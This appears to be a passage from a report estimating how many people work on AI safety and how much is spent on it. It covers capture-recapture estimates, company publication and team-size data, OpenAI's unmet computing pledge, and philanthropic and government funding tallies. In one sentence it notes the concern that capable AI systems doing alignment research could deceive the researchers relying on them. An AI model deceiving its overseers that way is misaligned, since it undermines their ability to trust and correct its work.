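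Neither article shows how 80,000 Hours reached its figure. When asked for a breakdown by type of risk, Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, replied that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer work from a superforecaster (a person with a strong record in forecasting contests), but that the work hadn't been published. For misalignment alone, Todd was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on knowing the organisations in the field. This informed judgement is more useful for ruling out very large numbers than for distinguishing 1,500 from 5,000.

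80,000 Hours used to give a much lower figure. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised its estimate from 300 to 400 FTEs. About three quarters of them did technical research, the same split McAleese had found a few months earlier. Hilton's 90 percent confidence interval was 200 to 1,000, so the estimate was very uncertain even when the field was small. Growth can't explain all of the rise from 400 to a few thousand in under four years, because the newer figure includes more of the people who work outside dedicated organisations.

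### Estimating how many people are missing

Comparing two incomplete lists of people gives a rough estimate of how many are on neither. Ecologists use the method to estimate animal populations, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many people have a disease.

Suppose one list has 600 people named on the staff pages of safety organisations, another has 900 authors of recent safety papers, and 150 people are on both. The staff list therefore includes 150 of the 900 authors, or one in six. If it also includes one in six of all safety researchers, there are six times 600, or 3,600:

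total = people on list A × people on list B / people on both = 600 × 900 / 150 = 3,600

Together, the two lists contain 1,350 different people, so the estimate implies that another 2,250 are on neither. With 150 people on both lists, chance alone gives the estimate a margin of error of about 450 either way.

The larger problem is that the calculation assumes the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Well-known researchers are more likely both to have a staff page and to publish, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If this raised the overlap to 300, the formula would give only 1,800.

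The error goes the other way when the lists cover different kinds of people. In the next example, the true number of researchers is 3,600, but the staff list mostly covers people at nonprofits and the author list mostly people at universities.

| Sector | True number | On the staff list | On the author list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 600 | 480 | 50 | 40 | 600 |
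| Universities | 3,000 | 120 | 850 | 34 | 3,000 |
| Both together | 3,600 | 600 | 900 | 74 | About 7,300 |

In this example, combining the sectors before applying the formula doubles the answer. Estimating each sector separately and adding the results gives the right total, because the example's lists are independent within each sector. Real lists won't be perfectly independent even within a sector, but separate estimates remove a large source of error and also give the split by sector.

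Mistakes in the lists also affect the estimate. In the first example, if differently spelled names hid 30 of the 150 matches, the estimate would rise to 4,500. If 300 of the 900 authors had been wrongly labelled as safety researchers, and none of them was on the staff list, removing them would lower the estimate to 2,400. The lists should also cover the same year, since people who join or leave the field in between reduce the overlap. The method can't count people who had no chance of appearing on either list, such as company staff who don't publish and whose employer doesn't name them.

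The result is also a number of people, so it has to be converted to FTEs to compare it with McAleese's figures. If the 600 nonprofit researchers in the example worked full time on safety and the 3,000 at universities spent 30 percent of their time on it, the 3,600 people would amount to 1,500 FTEs. Universities would have 83 percent of the people but 60 percent of the effort.

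## Estimating safety work inside AI companies

Companies' safety research is the least certain part of any estimate. Companies publish selectively, seldom say how many people work on safety, and don't list safety research separately in their accounts. Outsiders have to estimate it from published output, team sizes, computing power and guesses about cost.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that in 2025 companies also became less open about foundation models, the large models behind products such as chatbots, after becoming more open the year before. Stanford CRFM asks companies to report on themselves for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, but had to gather the information on six of them, including Anthropic and xAI, itself.

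### Published output

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016, the Anthropic posts to 2021 and the DeepMind papers to 2023. A Gemini language model used only the titles to estimate the probability that each post or paper was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded each safety probability to a yes or no, then fitted a curve to each company's results over time.

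Anthropic's safety share fell, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly from a lower level. The author was most surprised by Anthropic's decline and thought that someone judging only by current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. But the 90 percent confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the evidence for the ranking is weak.

The author mainly doubts that the units are comparable, because a post on a company's website and a paper in an index represent different amounts of work. OpenAI also seems to have a higher bar for blog posts than Anthropic. The decline at Anthropic could also mean that its product teams began posting more while its safety research stayed the same.

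The count also left out a separate blog where Anthropic's alignment researchers post much of their work. A reader listed 15 posts that appeared only there, many of them from 2025, and said there were more. If half of the 86 posts counted had been about safety, adding those 15 would raise the share from 50 to 57 percent. The effect would be largest in the most recent years, when the count shows the decline.

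A larger problem is that companies publish some kinds of research much more readily than others. They rarely share work that improves their best language models, but they publish much of their safety research, and Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of natural science. Suppose two companies each have 100 researchers, including ten in safety, and every researcher completes one project a year. Both publish half of their safety projects, a tenth of their language-model projects and four fifths of their science projects.

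| | Company without a science group | Company with a science group |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers: safety, language models, science | 10, 90, 0 | 10, 60, 30 |
| Publications: safety, language models, science | 5, 9, 0 | 5, 6, 24 |
| Safety share of researchers | 10% | 10% |
| Safety share of publications | 36% | 14% |

The two companies put the same share of their researchers into safety, but the first looks more than twice as committed when judged by the share of its publications that are about safety. For both companies, the share of publications overestimates the share of researchers working on safety.

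Counting only safety papers avoids the problem of unpublished capabilities work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices and includes a count of research relevant to extreme risks, such as work on interpretability, scalable oversight and dangerous-capability evaluation. The count excludes model cards (the documents that describe a new model) and papers on hallucinations.

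| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 31 May | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The other four companies, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, have none. Anthropic's yearly safety output almost tripled between 2023 and 2025, while its safety share fell in the January count. Both can be true if its other posts increased faster. OpenAI's safety share rose in the January count, but it published fewer safety papers in 2025 than in 2024. Anyone quoting either trend should say whether it refers to share or number.

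The index's trend may have a break after July 2025. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, collected the works up to then, and the institute's staff added the later ones. Different people may accept more or fewer papers under the same definition.

Lists of company papers also tend to have gaps. Delaney and colleagues found papers by searching titles for keywords and following links from company websites. A reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability research said they had missed about half of it. The researchers confirmed that most of the missing papers had appeared in neither search. They left them out because adding papers for only one company would have made the comparison uneven.

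### Work that companies don't publish

Delaney and colleagues list competition, security and the effort of writing a paper among the reasons companies withhold results. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) gives a sense of how much work goes unpublished at Google DeepMind. Shah and Farquhar's team, the company's main group for technical work on existential risk from AI, now focuses more on getting its methods into production. Most of the oversight group's effort goes into debate experiments that it has not yet published, and most of the team's work on mitigations is also unpublished.

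A safeguard built into a product can take months of work and produce no paper, so a company's paper count may fall even as its safety research becomes more useful. Difficulty getting permission to publish may also lower the count. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind told the January count's author that it was getting harder to obtain resources or approval to publish.

Some company effort appears in papers that other organisations lead. Shah and Farquhar's team advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years, while the index lists 16 works for Google DeepMind from the start of 2025 to May 2026. Advising on a project can take much less work than writing a paper, but advising on 70 could still take a lot of senior researchers' time.

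Company secrecy also hides some work by nonprofits and governments. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers need its approval to publish results of tests done before a model's release. It also said that some testers, including government bodies, prefer to keep their full findings private.

### Team sizes

The institute has surveyed companies on how many technical staff work on safety, but few have given a number. It asks companies to report full-time equivalents on each team, count each person once, and distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research.

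Three companies answered the survey for the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). xAI reported four FTEs, the Chinese company Zhipu called the figure confidential, and OpenAI said only that it had several teams. In the December 2025 edition, Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, reported 20 to 30, while OpenAI and Anthropic named teams but not their sizes. In 2026 Z.ai was again the only company to give a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams, and Google DeepMind left the question blank. The other four companies did not respond to the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

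Staff and journalists have supplied a few more figures. The table puts them next to the survey answers and McAleese's estimates for 2025.

| Date | Company | People | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | About 25 | The Superalignment team only |
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind | 30 to 50 | Alignment and frontier safety; not present-day safety or robustness |
| 2025 | Anthropic | 40 | McAleese's estimate of full-time technical safety staff |
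| 2025 | Google DeepMind | 30 | The same |
| 2025 | OpenAI | 15 | The same |
| July 2025 | xAI | 4 | Three on research and model improvements, one on product safety |
| December 2025 | Z.ai | 20 to 30 | Evaluation, safety and post-training teams |
| July 2026 | Z.ai | 10+ | A "Safety Center" for immediate product safety |

The halving of Z.ai's reported safety staff may reflect a change in who was counted. Its earlier answer included the post-training team, which probably does a lot of ordinary product development. The 2026 answer describes only product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's safeguards, so Z.ai's figure could be close to zero under a narrow definition of safety research. This would be consistent with the index, which lists no publications from the company.

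The Google DeepMind range comes from a member of its safety team, who said that any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on what is counted. The team grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent by August 2024. If it had 40 people by then, it had about 29 at the end of 2023 and 21 a year earlier. McAleese's estimate of 30 for 2025 is probably too low, because it is at the bottom of a range that was already a year old.

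The boundary has become harder to draw since then. Shah and Farquhar write that frontier safety work, once mostly done within their team, now involves "a huge number of teams across Google". Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* lists a mitigations team that bans abusive accounts and trains models to refuse dangerous requests. People would disagree about whether that work is safety research or part of running a product.

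McAleese's estimate of 15 people for OpenAI also looks low. OpenAI's 2026 survey answer lists eight safety subteams and projects, so 15 people would average fewer than two for each, unless many of them work on several. The company did lose many safety researchers in 2024, however. The heads of the Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May, and Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by late August, including the cofounder John Schulman.

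Older figures are also uncertain. Benaich and Hogarth (2022) estimated in *State of AI Report 2022* that about 300 safety researchers worked at large AI companies, up from fewer than 100 in the previous year's edition. Companies may have hired quickly, but a threefold rise in a year probably also reflects a wider definition or a better search. McAleese counted about 300 technical FTEs that year in the entire field, including nonprofits and universities. The two totals can't both be right under the same definition, and 300 is a poor baseline for calculating a growth rate.

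### Computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety. It said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had obtained by then, over four years, to finding ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. It disbanded the Superalignment team, which it had announced for this work, less than a year later.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Leike said publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Most of the sources said the problem got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman,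 in November 2023, though one said it had existed from the start.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It later said it was still keeping the commitment, which it interpreted as covering safety work across the company and not just one team. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which presented the computing power as part of setting up the team.

The wording would have made the promise difficult to check anyway. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the final year. The percentage referred to the computing capacity OpenAI had in July 2023, so the company could have kept its promise while safety's share of its computing fell steeply. If capacity doubled every year, a fixed amount equal to 20 percent of the total in the first year would be only 2.5 percent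 by the fourth. An amount equal to 5 percent in the first year would fall to about 0.6 percent.

The New Yorker later investigated the pledge. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of that investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent, which agrees with Kahn's sources. Other OpenAI staff also used computing power for safety work, so this figure for one team is not the share for the whole company, let alone the industry.

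No leading company appears to have published a figure for its own safety computing since then, and none of the 37 indicators in the 2026 index covers it. Companies are more open about the much smaller amounts they give to outsiders. Anthropic usually gives approved safety researchers $1,000 of credit for using its models, and OpenAI offers up to $1,000.

### Turning headcount into money

Without accounts to consult, the usual way to estimate a company's safety spending is to multiply the number of safety staff by the cost of each:

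annual spending = safety FTEs × (pay × overhead multiplier + computing per person)

McAleese used a simpler version, without a separate term for computing, to estimate that four companies together spent about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The inputs date from when Anthropic had only 164 employees.

| Company | Safety staff | Median pay | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
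| DeepMind | 5 to 20 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| OpenAI | 5 to 20 | $290,000 | $600,000 |
| Anthropic | 10 to 40 | $360,000 | $600,000 |
| Conjecture | 5 to 15 | $150,000 | $300,000 |

McAleese assumed that a person costs an employer about twice their pay, based on two nonprofits' tax returns. Total spending was 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. The Anthropic figure is lower than this rule gives, since doubling $360,000 gives $720,000. Correcting it would add about $3 million to the total for a team of 25.

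McAleese's headcounts for 2025 raise the estimate considerably. The newer list has 95 technical safety FTEs at those four companies, which would come to $48 million at the old costs per person. Including all 15 companies on the list, which together had 163 FTEs, raises the total further.

The old cost estimates are almost certainly too low now, because pay has risen and safety experiments use more computing power. The next table gives three updated estimates. The low one uses McAleese's headcount of 163. The middle and high ones raise it by 50 and 100 percent, because one reader of McAleese's post thought the true count might be higher by an amount in that range. The pay figures are assumptions and include company shares. The overhead multiplier is 1.5 instead of 2 because the table lists computing separately, while the nonprofits' spending already included some of it.

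| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety FTEs | 163 | 245 | 325 |
| Pay per person | $300,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Pay with overheads | $450,000 | $750,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Computing per person | $200,000 | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Total per person | $650,000 | $1,250,000 | $3,200,000 |
| Annual spending | $106 million | $306 million | $1.04 billion |

The low figure for computing is roughly what a MATS fellow would use in a year at the programme's limit of $16,000 a month. The high figure is what each member of a 25-person team would get from 1 percent of a $5 billion research computing budget. The middle figure is a guess.

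A reasonable estimate is that companies spend a few hundred million dollars a year on technical safety research. The $1 billion estimate would be right only if every input were high, which is unlikely. Not all 15 companies could afford $2 million of computing per person. Conjecture, for example, has a smaller research budget than OpenAI.

Computing is the largest source of uncertainty in the total. With the other inputs at their middle values, moving computing from its low to its high value raises the total from $233 million to $674 million. The same change in pay raises it from $233 million to $417 million, and in headcount from $204 million to $406 million. A rough figure for computing would therefore help much more than better information about salaries.

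These totals cover companies' own staff. They exclude grants to outside researchers, such as OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, which belong in a separate count. They also exclude product safety and policy staff, so a broad definition of safety research would give a higher total.

### AI agents and the value of a headcount

A headcount measures research effort only if researchers do about the same amount of work from year to year and from company to company. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are making that assumption less safe. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) includes "AI is building AI" among its main themes.

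Safety teams are automating their own work too. OpenAI lists "Automating Alignment" among its safety projects, and Google DeepMind has an engineering team for automated alignment research. Shah and Farquhar describe agents that compare two versions of a model and quickly show researchers how a safety technique has changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic expects AI systems to do much of the research behind its risk assessments and acknowledges that capable systems could deceive the people relying on them.

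When agents do part of the work, a team's output can grow much faster than its headcount. If agents do 80 percent of the work on each project, the same team can finish up to five times as many projects. If checking the agents' work takes a quarter of the time they save, people still spend 40 percent of the original time on each project, and output is only 2.5 times as high. The gain could be even smaller if the team is short of computing power or good ideas.

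Agents can also change the split between sectors. McAleese's list has 254 technical FTEs at nonprofits and 163 at companies. If agents multiplied output by 2.5 at companies but only by 1.5 at nonprofits, companies would overtake nonprofits without hiring anyone, doing the equivalent of 408 people's work compared with 381. Such a gap is plausible because company staff have more computing power and can often use new models before outsiders can. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that many of its own teams had begun using its latest model before external safety tests of it ended.

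If AI agents speed up safety and capabilities teams equally, the share of a company's research staff working on safety remains a fair guide to safety's share of the research effort. But agents may help capabilities teams more, because it is easier to check whether a program runs faster than whether a model is honest. Safety's share of the work would then fall even if its share of staff stayed the same.

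Spending measures a company's safety work better than headcount does, as long as it includes the computing that AI agents use. However, a company running its own model pays only for chips and electricity, while a nonprofit pays the list price to use it, so the same work appears cheaper at the company. Reporting computing in physical units, such as chip-hours, would avoid this problem, though chips differ in speed.

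### What companies would need to disclose

Four figures from each company would settle most of the uncertainty:

- technical safety FTEs, with product safety and longer-term research listed separately
- the share of research computing used for safety, including by agents, with the total it is a share of
- annual spending on safety research, and the company's total R&D spending for comparison
- the number of safety projects completed and the number published

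The Future of Life Institute already asks for the staff figures in its survey, so companies would not have to agree on a new format. A company can currently get credit in the index for taking part in the survey even if it leaves out its team sizes. Grading the staff figures separately would give companies more reason to supply them.

Some would probably still refuse, as Zhipu did in July 2025, because team sizes and computing budgets can be useful to competitors. National statistics offices face the same objection in ordinary R&D surveys, so they collect each firm's figures in confidence and publish only totals. A government body could do this for AI safety, but there are so few large companies that it would have to publish a single total for all of them. Readers could use that total to estimate the company sector's share, but not to check whether any one company had kept a promise like OpenAI's.

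## Adding up grants and government budgets

Philanthropies and governments pay for much of the safety research done outside companies, and they publish far more about their spending than companies do. But the published amounts include single grants, donors' yearly totals, five-year programme budgets and promises made at launch events, so adding them together gives a number with no clear meaning.

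### From a list of awards to yearly spending

A tally starts with a list of awards that records who paid whom, how much, when, for how long and for what. Funders' grant databases supply most of the entries, and nonprofits' tax filings and archived web pages fill some of the gaps. If a funder publishes both individual grants and a yearly total, the tally should include only one, because the total already contains the grants.

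The next step is to remove regranted money. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, spent about $4.3 million. The total is $50.3 million, but up to $3.1 million of that may be counted twice, because the fund received that amount from Open Philanthropy that year. The error can be much larger. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which also makes grants, received a cryptocurrency donation valued at $665 million. A tally that included both this gift and the institute's later grants would count some of the money twice, and would count the rest as spent when the institute may still hold it.

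Multi-year awards need to be spread over the years they cover. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found CSET at Georgetown University, which is $11 million a year if spread evenly. Counting the whole sum in 2019 would overstate funding for that year and understate it for the next four.

Pledges should be listed separately from payments. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, pledged about $160 million around its launch in 2022, and the exchange went bankrupt that November. Payments to named AI safety recipients come to $18.7 million, and estimates that include less well documented grants reach about $32 million. Some recipients later had to give money back. The fund also supported other causes, such as preventing pandemics, so part of the gap between $160 million and $18.7 million comes from this difference in scope rather than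 from unpaid pledges.

The last step is to decide how much of each award paid for safety research. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $6.56 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was a single general-support grant to OpenAI. General support pays for whatever the recipient does, and OpenAI was also working on making AI more capable. Without that grant, the 2017 figure is $13.2 million. The right number is somewhere between $13.2 million and $43.2 million, and anyone adding up grants should state what share of the grant they assume went to safety research.

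For a single award, the whole calculation is:

research spending per year = (amount paid − amount regranted) × research share / years covered

Suppose a funder promises a nonprofit $24 million over four years but pays $20 million. The nonprofit passes $4 million to another funder on the list and spends three quarters of the rest on research. The award adds (20 − 4) × 0.75 / 4, or $3 million a year, to the total. The $4 million is counted under the other funder's own grants.

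### A dataset of grants since 2005

The most detailed public attempt is a dataset from July 2026 that traces the genealogy of AI safety through 323 documented events between 2005 and June 2026. Each row gives a year, an organisation or person, a line of work, an amount if there is one, a source and the compiler's confidence in it. The compiler separated the money into four groups and did not add them together:

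- itemised grants, which total $763.6 million
- donors' yearly totals, such as $304.5 million for Open Philanthropy
- venture capital for safety start-ups, which comes to $268.5 million in five companies
- pledges, organisations' budgets and estimates for the whole field, which overlap too much to add up

Keeping the groups apart prevents some large errors. For example, Open Philanthropy's funding comes to $176.8 million by itemised grants and $304.5 million by yearly totals, and adding the two would count many of the same dollars twice. The difference is mostly grants that the compiler did not enter individually. Another tally, based on Open Philanthropy's grants database up to the end of 2024, reached $336 million, so even the yearly totals may be incomplete.

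Venture capital doesn't belong in a total of grants, because investors expect a return and start-ups spend part of their money on sales and product development. But it does pay for some research. Goodfire, an interpretability company that raised $50 million, has 29 technical FTEs on McAleese's list of safety organisations. An estimate that already counts those staff under companies should leave the investment out.

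The itemised grants break down as follows.

| Source | Itemised total |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $176.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $144.0 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $39.0 million |
| FTX Future Fund | $18.7 million |
| Seven smaller philanthropic sources | $36.8 million |
| Eight government bodies | $339.0 million |
| AI Safety Fund, run by a forum of AI companies | $9.2 million |

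Some of these entries are only loosely itemised. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, appears as six yearly totals that include some grants for causes other than AI. The dataset lists $42.3 million for the fund in 2023, but its AI safety grants that year came to about $30 million in a separate tally. Most of the government entries are announced programme budgets, which may not have been spent yet. The dataset has only 79 entries, while Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) made 226 grants in 2025 alone under its two funds most relevant to AI safety.

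The compiler concluded that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. Philanthropy still gave more over the whole period, $415 million compared with $339 million from governments, but all the government money dates from 2023 or later. Governments supplied 59 percent of the roughly $577 million in itemised grants from 2022 to mid-2026. The conclusion depends on how reliable the government entries are.

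### Checking the government figures

The largest government entry is $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. It combines the £100 million that the government announced in 2023 for the institute's predecessor, a taskforce, with the £27 million Alignment Project. OpenAI and other outside backers help fund the project, so part of the $159 million is company and philanthropic money. The government's share of the project's funding may also come out of the institute's ordinary budget, in which case adding the project to the budget counts that share twice.

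DSIT (2025), the institute's parent department, planned an ordinary budget for it of £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four financial years. DSIT's separate allocations for 2025/26 list the same £66 million. The four later years total £240 million, and each is 9 percent below 2025/26 in cash terms. The department says the money is meant to maintain current operations, and warns that its final spending may differ from these plans.

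Those plans are already out of date. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards, but gave no dates for the funding. If the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, the institute would have £100 million a year. If it all came in one year, the budget would triple to £180 million and then fall back.

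The same package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, work that most definitions would not count as AI safety research. The credits are also hard to compare with cash, because providing them may cost a company much less than their face value and the lab may not use them all.

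The second-largest government entry is $74 million for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Official plans give only ARIA's total budget, which is £184 million for 2025/26 and rises to £400 million by 2029/30. Most of that has nothing to do with AI safety. If Safeguarded AI runs for four years, it costs about £15 million a year, so counting ARIA's whole 2025/26 budget would overstate its safety spending about twelvefold.

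Exchange rates have a smaller but still significant effect. The dataset converts pounds at $1.25. In October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave the extra £120 million as $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, every British entry would be 7 percent larger for the same amount of research.

In the United States, a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is responsible for safety testing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by November 2026. Someone searching budget documents for only one of these names would miss some of the centre's funding.

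NIST's headline budget is also far larger than its spending on AI safety. Congress gave the agency $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, including at least $55 million for AI research and measurement. The explanatory statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets aside "up to $10,000,000" of that $55 million for the centre, or about 0.5% of NIST's budget. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress describe the $10 million as "allocated", although the statement sets it only as a maximum.

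In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) put the centre's current funding slightly higher, at $11.0 million, and the fiscal 2027 request at $28.0 million. The increase would pay for testing commercial AI systems, assessing Chinese models and research with outside partners, but also for speeding up innovation and the adoption of American AI abroad. Even if Congress approved the full increase, only part of it would fund safety research.

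Congress had not agreed to it by late 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill to authorise funding for the centre. An authorisation only permits spending, and the money has to come from a separate appropriation. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels for fiscal 2027 as unsettled, with a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Until Congress passes a full-year budget, $11 million is a better figure for the tally than $28 million.

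The UK institute's planned budget for 2026/27 is £60 million (about $80 million), roughly seven times the American centre's. The gap in public output may be even larger, because ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the American centre had stopped publishing its research. Counting papers would therefore miss the centre's current spending.

### Whether governments overtook philanthropy

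The next table converts the dataset's government entries to yearly amounts, using the dataset's exchange rates, and then removes work that is probably not research. The periods for Canada and Australia are the announced ones, and the National Science Foundation planned to spend its money over 2023 and 2024. The other periods are assumptions: two years for the UK's first £100 million, four for ARIA's programme and one for the rest. The UK's yearly figure leaves out the Alignment Project.

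| Government programme | Dataset total | Per year | Research per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $159 million | $63 million | $21 million |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | $74 million | $18 million | $18 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $36.5 million | $7 million | $7 million |
| US National Science Foundation | $20 million | $10 million | $7.5 million |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | $20 million | $5 million | $5 million |
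| US institute at NIST | $10 million | $10 million | None |
| DARPA, the US defence research agency | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| EU AI Office | $10 million | $10 million | None |
| Total | $339 million | $133 million | $69 million |

Dividing each amount by the number of years it covers moves Canada from third to seventh, because its CA$50 million covers five years. The UK institute stays first among governments and also passes the big philanthropies. Based on its yearly totals, Open Philanthropy averaged about $30 million a year from 2015 to 2024, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund averaged $24 million from 2020 to 2025. Spending in a single year can differ greatly from these averages, as in 2021, when Open Philanthropy spent $81.7 million.

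The last column depends on rough judgements. In McAleese's count, two thirds of the UK institute's staff were technical. The table assumes that they account for two thirds of the budget and spend half their time on research and the other half testing new models. This puts the institute's figure barely above ARIA's. The column subtracts $2.5 million a year from the National Science Foundation's figure because Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of its programme. It excludes the EU AI Office because that office enforces the AI Act, and the American institute because its main job is testing.

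This reading is strict, because designing new tests for dangerous capabilities is safety research by most definitions, and both institutes do it. The true total for research is probably between $69 million and $133 million a year. It would also be unfair to apply such a filter only to governments, since a good part of the philanthropic money did not pay for research either. The dataset assigns $326 million of its itemised grants to field-building, which includes training programmes and regranting funds as well as the British taskforce.

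Government and philanthropic funding are easier to compare year by year than in total. The government programmes running in 2024 come to about $118 million for that year, including any testing. Open Philanthropy says it spent about $50 million on technical safety that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $24 million, and the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy moved somewhat under $30 million. Those three add up to about $100 million, not counting Open Philanthropy's spending on AI policy. Governments and philanthropy were close in 2024, and the dataset shows governments well ahead mainly because it has few of Open Philanthropy's grants for that year. It lists only about $3.8 million in 2024 grants to three of the best-known recipients.

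In 2025 philanthropic funding clearly exceeded government funding. Government programmes come to about $128 million, using the UK institute's official £66 million and assuming that the American institute stayed at $10 million. Coefficient Giving's public grants under its two relevant funds total about $400 million. One of those funds also covers other catastrophic risks, and much of the money went to policy and training, so the total isn't comparable with the $50 million for technical research in 2024. But more than two thirds of the $400 million would have to be irrelevant for Coefficient Giving to fall below the government total.

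All of these figures leave out ordinary research funding. A professor with a general computer-science grant, or a doctoral student on a government scholarship, may write safety papers with money that no funder labelled as safety funding. One rough model gives a range of $220,000 to $64 million a year for this spending, and its compiler settled on about $1 million.

That seems much too low under a broad definition. ETO's count implies an average of over 9,000 safety articles a year from 2019 to 2024, mostly from universities and public institutes. Assuming each used only $20,000 of public money, the total would be over $180 million a year, more than all the programmes in the table combined. Governments may well be the largest funders of safety research in ETO's broad sense while philanthropies lead in funding research into catastrophic risks.

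### Philanthropic money in 2026

Philanthropic giving is growing quickly, but most figures for 2026 are plans or extrapolations. The table covers the five largest funders as of about mid-2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Reported for 2026 so far | Full-year figure | Basis of the full-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | No total | $1 billion | A post about its plans |
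| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $177 million | $350 million | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $130 million | $250 million | A guess from grants so far and a plan for all causes |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | No total | $100 million | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | None yet | $30 million | Midpoint of an announced $20–40 million |

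The full-year figures add up to $1.73 billion, more than three times the same funders' $525 million in 2025. The funders had reported giving or directing only about $307 million of the $1.73 billion, or 18 percent, to recipients. Another $1.13 billion comes from stated plans, and the remaining $293 million or so is extrapolated.

Coefficient Giving's planned $1 billion dominates the total. It would be as much as the organisation gave to all causes in 2025. That is possible, but its main AI fund had listed only 46 grants for 2026 by the middle of the year, compared with 184 for the whole of 2025. Funders often publish grants months after making them, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the plan is on track.

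Longview's figure comes from a running total on its website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The figure doubles that $177 million increase, which assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. Longview advises wealthy donors, and one or two very large gifts could account for most of the rise. A tally may also count its donors' gifts twice if it lists those donors under their own names. Still, the $177 million for six months is already more than a full year of funding from all the government programmes in the earlier table combined.

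The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. The $250 million is therefore a guess, and it overestimates the amount going to safety research. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that also supports animal welfare and other work outside AI, says it will give "up to" $100 million.

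Smaller funders add about $50 million to the 2026 total, but some of that money is counted twice. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to give about $20 million in its first round, gets its money from Tallinn, Coefficient Giving's main donor Dustin Moskovitz, and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others. A tally can avoid this double counting by recording how much each donor gave to the fund and subtracting that amount from the total for whichever source already includes it.

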